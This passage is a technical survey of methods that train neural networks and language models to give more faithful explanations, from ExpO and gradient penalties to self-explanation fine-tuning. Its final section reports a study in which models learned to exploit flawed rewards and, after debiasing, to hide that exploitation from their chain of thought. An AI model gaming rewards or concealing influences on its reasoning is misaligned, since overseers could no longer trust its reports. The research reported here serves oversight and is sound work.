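When data has meaningful columns, such as income or age, a person may want to know how changing one value would change the output. LIME can estimate this with a linear model, but the estimate can be badly wrong where the slope of the network's output changes sharply. The workshop paper *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Bob, who has been refused a loan and wants to know how to improve his application.

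Suppose a network gives credit scores of 600, 600 and 660 to applicants who earn $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. The best-fitting straight line for these scores rises by 3 points per $1,000. According to an explanation based on this line, an applicant who earns $30,000 would gain 30 points by earning $10,000 more, but the network would give them the same score.

ExpO, short for Explanation-based Optimization, trains the network to avoid such bends. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) describe it in the full version of the paper. For each training example, the method samples nearby points, fits a linear model to the network's outputs there, and adds the model's error to the quantity that training reduces:

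loss = prediction error + γ × average squared error of the local linear model

In the credit example, the line misses the three scores by 10, 20 and 10 points, so the penalty is (100 + 400 + 100) / 3 = 200. If the network gave the middle applicant a score of 630, the penalty would be zero. The penalty measures how far the network's output departs from a straight line, so it is zero for any straight line, however steep. The weight γ sets how much an accurate explanation matters relative to an accurate prediction.

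Plumb and colleagues apply the penalty throughout training, so ExpO is a way to train a network that is easy to explain. They did not test it on networks that had already been trained.

They measured two qualities of the explanations on unseen data. *Fidelity* is the linear model's average squared error near the input, and *stability* is how much the explanation changes between nearby inputs. Lower is better for both. On a dataset of house prices, LIME's fidelity error fell from 0.140 to 0.057 and its stability score from 0.0047 to 0.0012. Fidelity improved on all seven regression datasets, though on one the error only fell from 0.110 to 0.079. Prediction error fell on three datasets and stayed about the same on the others. The explanations of MAPLE, a method that learns from the data which inputs count as nearby, also improved on most measures, so the benefit wasn't limited to the kind of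 neighbourhood that ExpO trains on.

The workshop paper gives a theoretical reason to expect gains on unseen data. If the network's output varies by no more than a fixed amount within each neighbourhood, the fidelity error on new inputs is unlikely to be much larger than on the training inputs.

Plumb and colleagues ran a user study to test whether fidelity helps people. They asked participants to raise the predicted price of a house by a set amount, changing one feature at a time and seeing a new explanation after each change. The features had no names, so participants couldn't use what they knew about house prices. Each participant worked with an ordinary network and an ExpO network side by side. The researchers excluded six people who seemed to be clicking at random, leaving 54. Participants needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. When asked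 which explanations were more useful, 28 chose the ExpO network's, 11 chose the ordinary network's and 15 had no preference.

This is better evidence than a rating of how convincing the explanations sound, because participants had to use them to predict the network's behaviour. The task was also easier with the ExpO network for a simple program that relied only on the explanations. But the networks themselves also differed, and one with fewer bends may be easier to steer towards a target price whatever the explanation. A few participants preferred the ordinary network because they reached the target faster with it, probably as a result of unexpected jumps in its output.

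### Masked fine-tuning

Hase and colleagues had already added masked copies of text to the training data so that language models would be trained on masked input. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) extended the idea so that a classifier could handle any number of masked words. It used RoBERTa, which is trained to fill in masked words. Such models are usually trained with only 12% or 15% of the words masked, and fine-tuning on unmasked text can erase what they learned about the mask.

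*Masked fine-tuning* leaves half of each training batch unchanged. For each text in the other half, it masks a random share of the words, between 0% and 100%. The unmasked half preserves the model's ordinary performance, while the masked half trains it to respond sensibly when words are missing.

Across 16 classification datasets, the researchers found that masked fine-tuning did not reduce performance on ordinary text, although training took roughly twice as long. On two artificial reasoning tasks, some runs with the larger version of RoBERTa failed to train properly. The researchers also tested whether the models could handle missing words by masking every word, which left only the text's length as information. A sensible model should then do at least as well as one that always chooses the most common answer. Models with masked fine-tuning reached that level, but those with ordinary fine-tuning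 did not.

They also compared the models' internal activity on masked test texts with their activity on held-out data. A statistical test consistently accepted the masked texts as familiar only after masked fine-tuning. Acceptance does not prove that a text is familiar, because such a test can only detect unfamiliar inputs.

The researchers then scored attribution methods by masking the highest-ranked words and measuring how much more performance fell than with random masking. On a film-review dataset, the *leave-one-out* method, which masks one word at a time and records the change in output, scored 51.6, and the best gradient-based method scored 31.8. Both figures are for versions that distinguish words supporting the answer from words counting against it. Without that distinction, the gap was much smaller (16.6 against 13.7). A method that searches for the most damaging order in which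 to mask words scored 56.4, but it directly optimises the score.

It makes sense that methods that mask words do well on a model trained to handle masks. However, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar had no valid way to show that masked fine-tuning made the attributions more faithful. They would have needed to score the same methods after ordinary fine-tuning, but those scores are unreliable because the model is unfamiliar with masked text. Their case for the improvement is therefore mainly theoretical.

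### Agreement and validity

These three methods date from 2019 to 2024. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, state more generally what such training has to achieve. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* means that the attribution correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model or its input, within a chosen tolerance ξ:

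|actual change in output − predicted change in output| ≤ ξ

*Validity* means that training prepared the model for the kind of change in question. Suppose an attribution implies that masking a word will lower an answer's score by 2.0, and masking it actually lowers the score by 1.9. With a tolerance of 0.2, the attribution meets the agreement condition. But the result is meaningful only if the model learned during training what a mask stands for.

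Each of the older methods mainly addresses only one of the conditions. DiET and masked fine-tuning mainly target validity. After masked fine-tuning, leave-one-out scores are exactly right for removing single words, but they may still be wrong for removing two words together. ExpO mainly targets agreement, because its penalty measures how far a linear explanation is from predicting the network's output at nearby points.

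Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built both conditions into the training of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. They say the idea of training a model on masked inputs comes from masked fine-tuning, and they extend it to *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns language. They argue that fine-tuning gives weaker guarantees because it has to reorganise what the model has already learned.

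Steerling-8B learns by reconstructing text in which anything from a few words to nearly all of them may be masked, so a mask comes to mean that the position holds no information. To score a word, the researchers move its internal representation in small steps from the mask to the actual word and add up the effects on the output. Masking replaces whole words, so training covers the two ends of this path but not the blends between them, although the researchers say that the model was trained on the states along it. The paper's four interpretability measures don't test whether the word scores predict the effect of masking.

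Those measures are about *concepts*, which are human-readable topics such as "state elections". Just before the model chooses its next word, its internal state passes through a module that splits it into a sum of concepts. The score of each candidate word splits in the same way:

score = part from named concepts + part from unnamed concepts + remainder

This sum is exact, so the predicted effect of removing a concept's term from it is also exact. The concepts' names can still be inaccurate, though. An AI judge compared each name with the words that the concept promotes, and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5. The named and unnamed concepts together accounted for about 88% of the scores, but readers can understand only the named ones.

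One problem with the model shows why validity matters. The researchers expected that adding a concept to the model's internal state would steer its writing towards that topic. This did not work reliably late in pretraining, and they concluded that it failed because training had never included such changes.

Building a model this way takes more work and computation than fine-tuning. The researchers had to label their training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and pretraining took about 21 days on 320 processors. The model came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This approach also can't make an existing model easier to explain, so the model would have to be replaced.

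### Adding the ability to explain

Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, found a less compute-intensive way to change an existing image classifier. They train a model once, on one set of images, to explain its predictions, and then add that ability to other classifiers by arithmetic on their parameters.

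Their classifiers all start from CLIP, a model from OpenAI that connects images with text, and divide each picture into 49 square patches. The researchers fine-tuned two copies on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. One copy learned only to classify. The other also learned to produce an attribution for each patch, using target attributions from Kernel SHAP. This method hides many random combinations of patches and estimates from the results how much each patch contributes. Subtracting the first copy's parameters from the second's leaves what they call an *explainability vector*. They then added this difference to a classifier for another task, such as recognising traffic signs:

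new parameters = traffic-sign classifier + 0.7 × (copy that explains − copy that only classifies)

The new classifier produces its attributions together with its answer, without the hundreds of extra runs that Kernel SHAP needs. Across ten datasets, average accuracy fell from 89.0% to 88.6%. The overlap between the ten highest-scoring patches and Kernel SHAP's top ten rose from 0.076 to 0.279. Training each classifier directly on Kernel SHAP attributions for its own task gave an overlap of 0.328.

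The researchers also masked patches in order of importance to see whether the attributions matched the new classifier's behaviour. They used four measures on ten datasets. The attributions did at least as well as Kernel SHAP in 36 of the 40 comparisons, and beat random attributions in all 40. However, training did not prepare the classifier for masked images, so these tests have the weakness DiET was designed to remove.

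Adding a random vector of the same length had almost no effect, so the direction of the change matters. In another control, the researchers trained a vector on target attributions that they had shuffled among the images. This vector still produced 96% of the improvement in the overall ranking of patches, but only 57% of the improvement in finding the most important patch. Much of the gain therefore came from a pattern that depends little on the particular image.

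Another experiment shows that the attributions depend on the classifier. Yoshikawa and colleagues made images that each contained a digit and an item of clothing, and added the same vector to a digit classifier and a clothing classifier. For the digit classifier, 57% of the top patches were on the digit, which covered 15% of the image. For the clothing classifier, 92% were on the clothing, which covered 22%. A fixed pattern could not have produced this difference, because both classifiers were given the same images.

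### Whether the attribution describes the network in use

An objection to all of these methods is that the attribution describes the adjusted network rather than the original. For example, if a bank makes decisions with its original network but shows customers explanations from an adjusted copy, those explanations could accurately describe the copy but not the network that made the decisions.

The objection is weak if the new network replaces the old one. The new network then needs to do the job as well as the old one did, and the small changes in accuracy suggest that it does. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar require replacement, saying that the model people test should be the same one they deploy. Where certification rules forbid changes to a deployed model, Yoshikawa and colleagues recommend Kernel SHAP or another method that doesn't alter the model.

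If the original network stays in use, the adjusted one has to match it closely, not just give the same answers. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues cite research showing that models with equal accuracy can have contradictory attributions for the same input. If every camel in the test photographs stands on sand, two classifiers can agree on all of them even though one relies on the hump and the other on the sand. DiET's agreement of 99.5% or more would not reveal this difference.

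The two networks must also respond differently to some inputs, because the training was meant to change how the network reacts to altered inputs. Suppose the original classifier can misclassify a photograph when part of the sky is blank. An attribution from the adjusted copy may correctly show that the sky doesn't matter in normal photographs, but it would mislead someone whose dirty camera lens hides the sky, because the original classifier could fail on those pictures.

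The best evidence that an adjusted copy can explain the original comes from DiET's X-ray experiment. Bhalla and colleagues moved the noise patch from the "normal" images to the "pneumonia" images, and the original network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so it had relied on the patch. The adjusted copy's attributions mostly marked that patch. DiET's attributions also did better than most gradient-based ones when tested on the original networks. But the X-ray experiment was an easy case, because the network relied on a single obvious clue and the adjustment had hardly changed it.

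For one house, ExpO's penalty reduced the error of LIME's explanation from 1.15 to 0.02 and the number of features with a visible effect from eleven to seven. It also changed the estimated effect of one feature from −0.3 to −0.5. Some of these changes may have corrected mistakes in the first explanation, and others may have occurred because the network trained with the penalty computes prices differently from the one trained without it. Plumb and colleagues did not measure how closely the two networks' outputs matched, so the second explanation is weak evidence about the first network.

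The transfer experiments offer indirect evidence about the original classifiers, because Yoshikawa and colleagues compared the changed classifiers' attributions with Kernel SHAP attributions computed before the change. The overlap was 0.279. A second run of Kernel SHAP on the unchanged classifiers, with the same number of hidden combinations, overlapped with the first by only 0.211. By this measure, the changed classifiers' attributions described the original classifiers at least as well as a second run of Kernel SHAP did. Some of the 0.279 overlap probably comes from the general pattern that also appeared after training on shuffled attributions.

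## Training attribution maps to match a chosen target

A more direct approach than DiET, ExpO or masked fine-tuning is to include the attribution itself in the training, together with a *target*, which is the map that the attribution should match. Training then reduces a sum of this form:

loss = prediction error + λ × distance between the attribution and the target

The weight λ sets how much matching the target counts during training. The effect of this training depends on where the target comes from. Suppose a neural network recognises horses by a source tag, as Lapuschkin and colleagues' classifier did, and a person supplies a target that marks the horse but not the tag. A map that matches this target is accurate only if training also makes the network stop using the tag.

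### Human marks as the target

The best-known method of this kind comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. People mark the parts of each input that should not matter, and training penalises the network's *input gradients* there. An input gradient is a slope, which measures how fast the output changes when one input value changes slightly. The target is a slope of zero at every marked value. The method sets no target for the unmarked values because nobody knows in advance how large their slopes should be. The full formula is:

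loss = prediction error + λ₁ × Σ (*A* × slope of the summed log-probabilities)² + λ₂ × Σ (parameter)²

*A* is 1 for a marked value and 0 for any other, and the last term is a standard penalty on large parameters. The marked values stay in the input because people's marks can be imprecise, and a penalty does less harm than deletion if a mark is wrong.

Ordinary test accuracy can't show whether the method has worked, because test images often contain the same false clues as the training images, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. Ross and colleagues therefore made Decoy MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. The shade of the square gives away the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images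 right but only 55% of the test images, whereas the same kind of network scored 96% on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to that level.

Another experiment combined measurements of breast tumours with unrelated measurements of iris flowers, paired so that the flower measurements also predicted the diagnosis. Without the penalty, removing the flower columns from the test data lowered average accuracy from 92% to 81%. With the penalty, removing them barely changed accuracy.

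Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. This doesn't work if the held-out data contain the false clue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. If λ₁ is far too high, the network does no better than guessing.

### How a map can improve while the reliance stays

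A slope describes the effect of a very small change, and removing a watermark is a large one. Suppose a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a horse:

output = sigmoid(4 × (*s* + *w*) − 2)

Here *s* measures how visible a horse is and *w* how strong the watermark is, both from 0 to 1. The sigmoid function turns any score into a probability. For a picture with a full watermark and no horse (*s* = 0, *w* = 1), the output is 0.88. The slope of the output with respect to *w* is 0.42, so a gradient map would highlight the watermark.

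Now suppose that training multiplies the score by five:

output = sigmoid(20 × (*s* + *w*) − 10)

The output for the same picture is now 0.99995, and the slope for the watermark has fallen to about 0.0009, so the watermark has almost vanished from the map. But without the watermark the output would drop to 0.00005, so the network relies on it even more than before. The slope is tiny only because the output probability is so close to 1 that a small change in the watermark barely affects the output.

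Ross and colleagues avoid this blind spot by penalising the slopes of log-probabilities. In the example, the slope of the summed log-probabilities of "horse" and "not horse" goes from about −3 to about −20, so the squared penalty rises from about 9 to 400, which discourages the change. But neither version works if the score itself plateaus. If the score stopped rising once *s* + *w* reached 0.9, both slopes would be zero at *w* = 1, and removing the watermark would still take the output from near 1 to near 0.

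Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, found a similar mismatch in real networks. They added short strings of letters to knee X-rays, with a different string for each of five grades of arthritis, and trained networks to predict the grade. Then they shuffled the strings in the test images. One method they tried was a gradient penalty based on Ross and colleagues' work.

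Their own method penalises activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an image. The networks were convolutional, which means their layers preserve the layout of the image, so marking the string on the image also shows where its activations are in each layer. The penalty is the total activation in the marked area, averaged over several layers. The method used about a quarter of the training time and half the memory of the gradient-based methods.

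The table gives their results for the VGG-16 network design. Errors are in grades, and the last column shows the share of the string's pixels that were among the 25% of the image's pixels with the largest gradients.

| Training | Error, strings match grades | Error, strings shuffled | String pixels among the largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 1.59 | 66% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.28 | 1.17 | 2% |
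| Activation penalty | 0.40 | 0.59 | 7% |
| Ordinary, on X-rays without strings | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1% |

The gradient penalty removed nearly all of the string from the map, but shuffling the strings still quadrupled the network's error. The network trained with the activation penalty relied on the string much less, even though slightly more of it remained on the map, so comparing only the maps would have led to choosing the wrong network.

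The gradient penalty did work in some other cases. On chest X-rays, for example, it made the same design almost insensitive to swapped strings. Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using validation images with shuffled strings, which a hospital would not have if it had not yet noticed the false clue.

### Penalising slopes across a region

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address the weakness of using the slope at a single point. Their method, R4, varies the marked values by up to a distance ε and penalises the largest slope it finds. This also limits the effect of larger changes, because if the slope never exceeds δ between two inputs a distance *d* apart, their outputs differ by at most δ × *d*.

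If the region is too small, the search can miss the steepest slope. In the watermark example, the slope peaks at 5 when the watermark is at half strength, so the search has to extend 0.5 from the full watermark to find that peak. A search limited to 0.2 would find a slope of only 0.05.

Finding the largest slope exactly is impractical for a big network, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations: sampling the region at random, searching step by step for steeper slopes, and calculating an upper limit on the slope. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the predefined group of images where the network does worst. A network that relies on a false clue tends to do badly on the group where the clue is missing or misleading.

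| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Ross and colleagues' penalty | Best earlier method | R4, upper limit | R4, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22% | 85% | 88% | 95% | 95% |
| Skin lesions | 52% | 63% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Plants | 53% | 65% | 76% | 82% | 82% |

These are strong results, though the last column shows the best of three versions for each dataset. Random sampling reached 78% on skin lesions but only 66% on plants, where its results varied widely between runs. The upper-limit version was more consistent, but on skin lesions it beat the earlier method by less than a point. Ghitu and colleagues report that R4 can work with marks on just 20% of the training examples.

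Gradient penalties alone may achieve less on larger and more varied data. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, trained networks on more than a million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, with maps of each object's essential features. They then tested the networks on images with noise added outside those features. Accuracy on these images was 52.0% after ordinary training and 54.4% with a gradient penalty. Training on images with similar noise raised it to 59.2%, and combining the two methods raised it to 63.9% with no loss of accuracy on normal photographs. The test favours networks trained on noise, but the results also suggest that the gradient penalty alone did little to stop the network using the background.

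### Targets drawn by another network

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that models that handle both images and text are quickly removing the bottleneck of drawing marks by hand. But automatic marks can be wrong for the task. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), Hong, Chen and colleagues tested targets from Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines the objects in a picture. Classifiers trained to match these outlines were less accurate on six of eight datasets than classifiers trained without a target.

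Their own method, ALIGN, trains a second network, the *masker*, to draw the target. The masker learns to find a small, smooth region of the image that makes this difference as large as possible:

confidence in the correct label from the region alone − confidence from the rest of the image

Training alternates between updating the masker and updating the classifier, whose attribution must match the masker's latest region. The target therefore depends partly on what the classifier already uses, unlike a target marked by a person. The resulting maps were better than those from ordinary training on seven of the eight datasets for sufficiency and on seven for comprehensiveness.

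But a target of this kind contains no independent information about what should matter. If the classifier relied on a watermark, the masker could choose the watermark, and training would then reinforce the mistake. Hong and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection of photographs and tested them on others, in 12 combinations. ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in eight combinations and less accurate than ordinary training in the other four.

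### A second explanation method as the target

When two attribution methods disagree about a network, users have little basis for choosing between them. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train the network so that the two methods agree:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between the two attributions

They measure how much two attribution methods disagree using two correlations, one between the methods' scores and one between their rankings of the features. The first method is the gradient at the input. The second, *integrated gradients*, is based on the average gradient along a straight path from a neutral starting point to the input.

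On California housing data, the researchers checked how often the two methods agreed about which of two features mattered more. Agreement on unseen data rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose from 56% to 79% between LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The training used neither of these methods, so the improvement was not specific to the original pair.

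However, consensus training lowered accuracy on the housing data from 84.9% to 83.2%. This removed about half of the network's advantage over a linear model, which reached 81.5% and which people can understand without any attribution method. The loss mattered less on another dataset, where accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.1% but the linear model reached only 73.3%. On a third dataset, accuracy hardly changed.

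Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that agreement between methods does not alone make a network more interpretable. They see it as a sanity check that makes the choice of method less important. Because two methods can agree on a useless explanation, the researchers also added columns of random numbers to the data and counted how often a random column ranked among the five most important features. After training, the rate for LIME on one dataset fell from 11.8% to 9.1%. The rate for SHAP on the housing data rose from 8.7% to 20.4%, though random rankings would have given more than 98%. The explanations therefore still contained information, but the test can't show whether the scores for the real columns were right.

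Disagreement between attribution methods can also be a useful warning. In the second version of the watermark example, the slope of the output is 0.0009 at full watermark, but it averages 0.9999 between no watermark and full watermark, so integrated gradients would reveal the reliance that the plain gradient misses. The two methods would agree if the output instead rose in a straight line as the watermark got stronger. Both would then correctly show that the watermark matters, but the network would still rely on it. Making the network ignore the watermark would require a different kind of training.

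### Changing the feature itself

A map that doesn't highlight a false clue is weak evidence that the network ignores it, and researchers have trained networks to produce misleading maps with little loss of accuracy. A map that does highlight the clue doesn't prove that the network uses it, either. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. The watermark was a useful clue only in the first version, where it appeared faintly on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second version it appeared on half of each, and in the third it didn't appear at all.

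All three kinds of network nevertheless produced maps that gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, depending on the attribution method. The watermark's role in training, as a clue or as noise, explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly highlight whatever stands out in the image. They tested five attribution methods, but not the plain gradients that Ross and colleagues penalise.

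Changing how often watermarks appeared on dogs and cats in the test images revealed which network relied on them. When most of the watermarks were on dogs, the network that had learned to use them as a clue gave a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat 92% of the time. This fell to 79% when watermarks were equally common on both animals. For the network trained with watermarks spread evenly across dogs and cats, the figure was 89% in both tests.

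To settle whether a network relies on a particular feature, researchers can change only that feature and see whether the output changes. Swapping one familiar value for another, as Zhang and colleagues did with the strings on the X-rays, is safer than covering the area with a blank patch that the network has never seen. Clark and colleagues' results cast doubt on heat maps as proof of reliance, but Lapuschkin and colleagues' conclusion about the horse classifier still stands because they also cut out the tag and pasted it onto another picture.

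## Fine-tuning a language model on explanations found by experiment

Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of a horse photograph and found that the classifier relied on the tag. An image classifier cannot put such a finding into words, but a language model can write statements about itself, and researchers can train it to make them accurate. They run experiments on the model, write down what the experiments show, and fine-tune the model to give that account when asked.

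In the temple-mound case, the model chose Hohokam with the professor's sentence and Mississippian without it. A training example could therefore pair the question "Would your answer change without the professor's opinion?" with the reply "Yes, to Mississippian". This reply is the *label*, the response that training treats as correct. The training data also need cases in which the professor's opinion made no difference, or the model could learn to answer "Yes" every time.

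### One-word explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried a simple version of this with Tulu-2, a chat model built on Llama 2, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. The model judged whether social media posts were positive or negative, decided whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, and sorted news headlines by topic.

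The researchers found the labels with the leave-one-out method, which replaces one word at a time with a placeholder. Suppose the model is 95% confident that "I hate waking up early" is negative, and 40% confident without "hate". The influence of "hate" is the difference, 0.55, and if no other word scores higher, "hate" becomes the basis of the label. Doi and colleagues used this word to write explanations in three styles. In the *attribution* style, the model names the word; in the *redaction* style, it copies out the text with the word blanked out; and in the *counterfactual* style, it replaces the word with one that should change its own answer, as in "I love waking up early". They trained a separate model for each style and task on about 50,000 explanations, mixed with 10,000 of Tulu-2's original training examples to preserve its other skills.

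An explanation passed the test if making the edit it implied changed the model's answer. The table shows the pass rates of the 13-billion-parameter model before and after training.

| Style | Posts | Sentence pairs | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redaction | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Counterfactual | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

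Across both model sizes, the pass rate rose in 15 of 18 comparisons. Extra practice at the tasks does not explain the gains, because training on correct classifications instead of explanations lowered the pass rate in 12 of the 18. Doi and colleagues also found some improvement on tasks and styles that the training had not included.

Most explanations still failed the test after training, and so did most of the labels. On posts, 30.0% of the 7-billion-parameter model's explanations passed after training, up from 12.4% before, while 34.2% of its attribution labels passed. Often there was no single word whose removal would change the answer. With only two possible answers, the most influential word is also the one whose removal is most likely to change the answer, so labels naming other words could hardly have passed more often. The trained model was therefore close to the highest pass rate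 it could have reached.

Errors in the attribution method carry over into the labels. Leave-one-out can give low scores to words that stand in for each other, such as "like" and "great" in the film review. The label would then name only one of them, or even an unimportant word, and the model would learn to give an incomplete explanation. The test cannot reveal every such error, because it replaces words with the same placeholder used to produce the labels. If the model reacts oddly to the placeholder, both the label and the test can be misleading.

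Training on explanations also affected the models' answers. Doi and colleagues saw no significant loss of accuracy overall, but accuracy dropped sharply in some cases. On headlines, it fell from 75.0% to 53.2% for the smaller model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the larger one after training on attribution labels. The labels came from experiments on the original model, so they may no longer be true of a model whose answers have changed this much.

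### Explaining internal computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, avoid this problem by leaving the model they want to explain, the *target*, unchanged. They fine-tune only a second model, the *explainer*, which can start as a copy of the target. The labels therefore remain true of the target however much the explainer changes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, but they think explaining the original model is more useful.

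They also ask about what happens inside the model. In a language model, each layer computes a list of activations for every word. A *feature* is a direction in these activations, and researchers try to find features that respond to a recognisable kind of input. The explainer learns to answer three types of question:

| Question | How the researchers find the label | Example of a label |
|---|---|---|
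| What does this feature represent? | Find the texts that activate it most and describe them | City names |
| What would *patching* an activation do? | Process "Paris is the capital of", but swap in an activation from "Rome is the capital of" | The output would change to "Italy" |
| What would removing some of the input do? | Delete a hint from a multiple-choice question | The answer would change to C |

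For the questions about features and patching, the explainer receives the feature or activation itself, in the place where a word's numbers would normally go. Training then minimises this loss:

loss = −average of log *P*(label | question)

*P* is the probability the explainer assigns to the exact wording of the label. A label with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss before averaging, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. The formula has no term for whether the label is true.

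Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B as an explainer, with Llama-3.1-8B also as the target, and compared it with two baselines. One is Llama-3.1-8B without the training. The other is a *nearest-neighbour* baseline, which finds the most similar feature in the training data and repeats its description. This is roughly what an explainer could achieve by memorising.

| | Trained | Nearest neighbour | Untrained |
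|---|---|---|---|
| New features: similarity to the reference description (0–100) | 76.2 | 58.5 | 40.1 |
| Whole activations: how well the description predicts them | 49.7 | 38.9 | 43.3 |
| Patching: answers exactly right | 48.6% | not tested | 3.2% |
| Removing a hint: answers exactly right | 63.8% | not tested | 8.1% |

(The second row is a correlation multiplied by 100. A second model reads the description and predicts how strongly each word in a text will match the activation.)

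The explainer did better than memorising would allow, even on whole activations, though it was trained only on features. With only 0.8% of the training features, it reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure. Explainers that started from the target model usually did better than those that started from an unrelated model.

The patching result is weaker evidence that the explainer can read activations. An explainer that Li and colleagues trained without the activation still got 45.2% of the answers exactly right, compared with 48.6% for one trained with it. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the text of the question, which included the possible answers and the location of the swap.

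Li and colleagues also examined 100 feature descriptions that an AI judge had scored zero. They attributed only about 27% to unexplained mistakes by the explainer, about 44% to vague or wrong reference labels, 18% to features that were almost never active, and 11% to the judge. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", but its reference label was technical terms about computing. The explainer correctly described the feature as marking comparisons and contrasts. A trained explainer can therefore be more accurate than some of its labels, probably because scattered mistakes in the training data don't form a pattern to learn. It could still learn mistakes that the labelling method makes consistently.

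### Verbalization fine-tuning

A model that can predict a hint's effect when asked may still not mention the hint in its ordinary reasoning. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) train models to disclose such influences in their chain of thought. They address *reward hacking*, in which a model learns during reinforcement learning to exploit a flaw in the reward. They apply their method, *verbalization fine-tuning*, before reinforcement learning, so that if the model later learns to exploit a flaw, it will mention this in its reasoning.

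The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. They then prepared a training example according to what happened:

- If the cue changed the answer and the reasoning did not disclose it, Claude 4 Sonnet edited the reasoning from the run *without* the cue. It made as few changes as possible, acknowledging the cue's influence and ending with the answer that the cue suggested.
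- If the cue changed the answer and the reasoning disclosed it, the researchers kept the response. Llama almost never produced one of these.
- If the cue did not change the answer, they used the reasoning from the run without the cue, so that the model would learn not to mention cues that made no difference.

Turpin and colleagues edited the reasoning that the model produced without the cue, because a cue often biases the reasoning towards the answer it suggests. One question was about a state law against buying from companies that do business with Cuba. The model's original reasoning rejected option B and chose C, because the law interfered with the federal government's authority. The edited version says that an earlier response pointed to B and is now influencing the analysis, and that the answer is B.

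The fine-tuning used two kinds of cue: a black square next to an option, and a wrong answer that the researchers had inserted as the model's own first response. The reinforcement learning that followed used these and five others, including the Stanford professor. On 90% of the questions, it rewarded the model for choosing the wrong answer that the cue suggested. The researchers then measured how much of this exploitation a reader of the reasoning would miss:

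undisclosed exploitation = (1 − disclosure rate) × share of answers that the cue influenced

The experiment compared verbalization fine-tuning to no preparation and to *debiasing*, which trains the model to reason as if the cue were absent. The results are averages over the five cues left out of the fine-tuning.

| Preparation | Disclosure rate, before → after reinforcement learning | Undisclosed exploitation, before → after |
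|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| Debiasing | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the debiased model seldom followed the cues, so debiasing looked like the best preparation. After training with the flawed reward, all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time, and the debiased model had learned not to mention them. Verbalization fine-tuning led the model to disclose nearly all of its exploitation but did not reduce it. When the researchers left three cues out of the reinforcement learning, the models still became more likely to follow them. Undisclosed exploitation of those cues was 15% with verbalization fine-tuning and 63% with no preparation.

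The 94% disclosure rate is weak evidence that the model could distinguish when a cue influenced its answer. By the end of training, the cue determined nearly every answer, so a model that always mentioned it would almost always be right. Turpin and colleagues therefore looked at earlier stages and averaged the disclosure rate with the share of uninfluenced cases in which the model didn't mention the cue. Guessing would give 50%. The model's score rose from 68% before reinforcement learning to 77% during it, then fell to 57% as the model began to mention the cue almost every time. The disclosures also became less informative, often mentioning the cue but not what the answer would have been without it.

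On ordinary questions, verbalization fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 73% to 70%. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was 63%, compared with 65% for a model that had not been fine-tuned first. Turpin and colleagues also warn that on harder tasks, where a model may need to reason its way to an exploit, training it to discuss exploits could lead it to find some it would otherwise have missed.

### Introspection adapters

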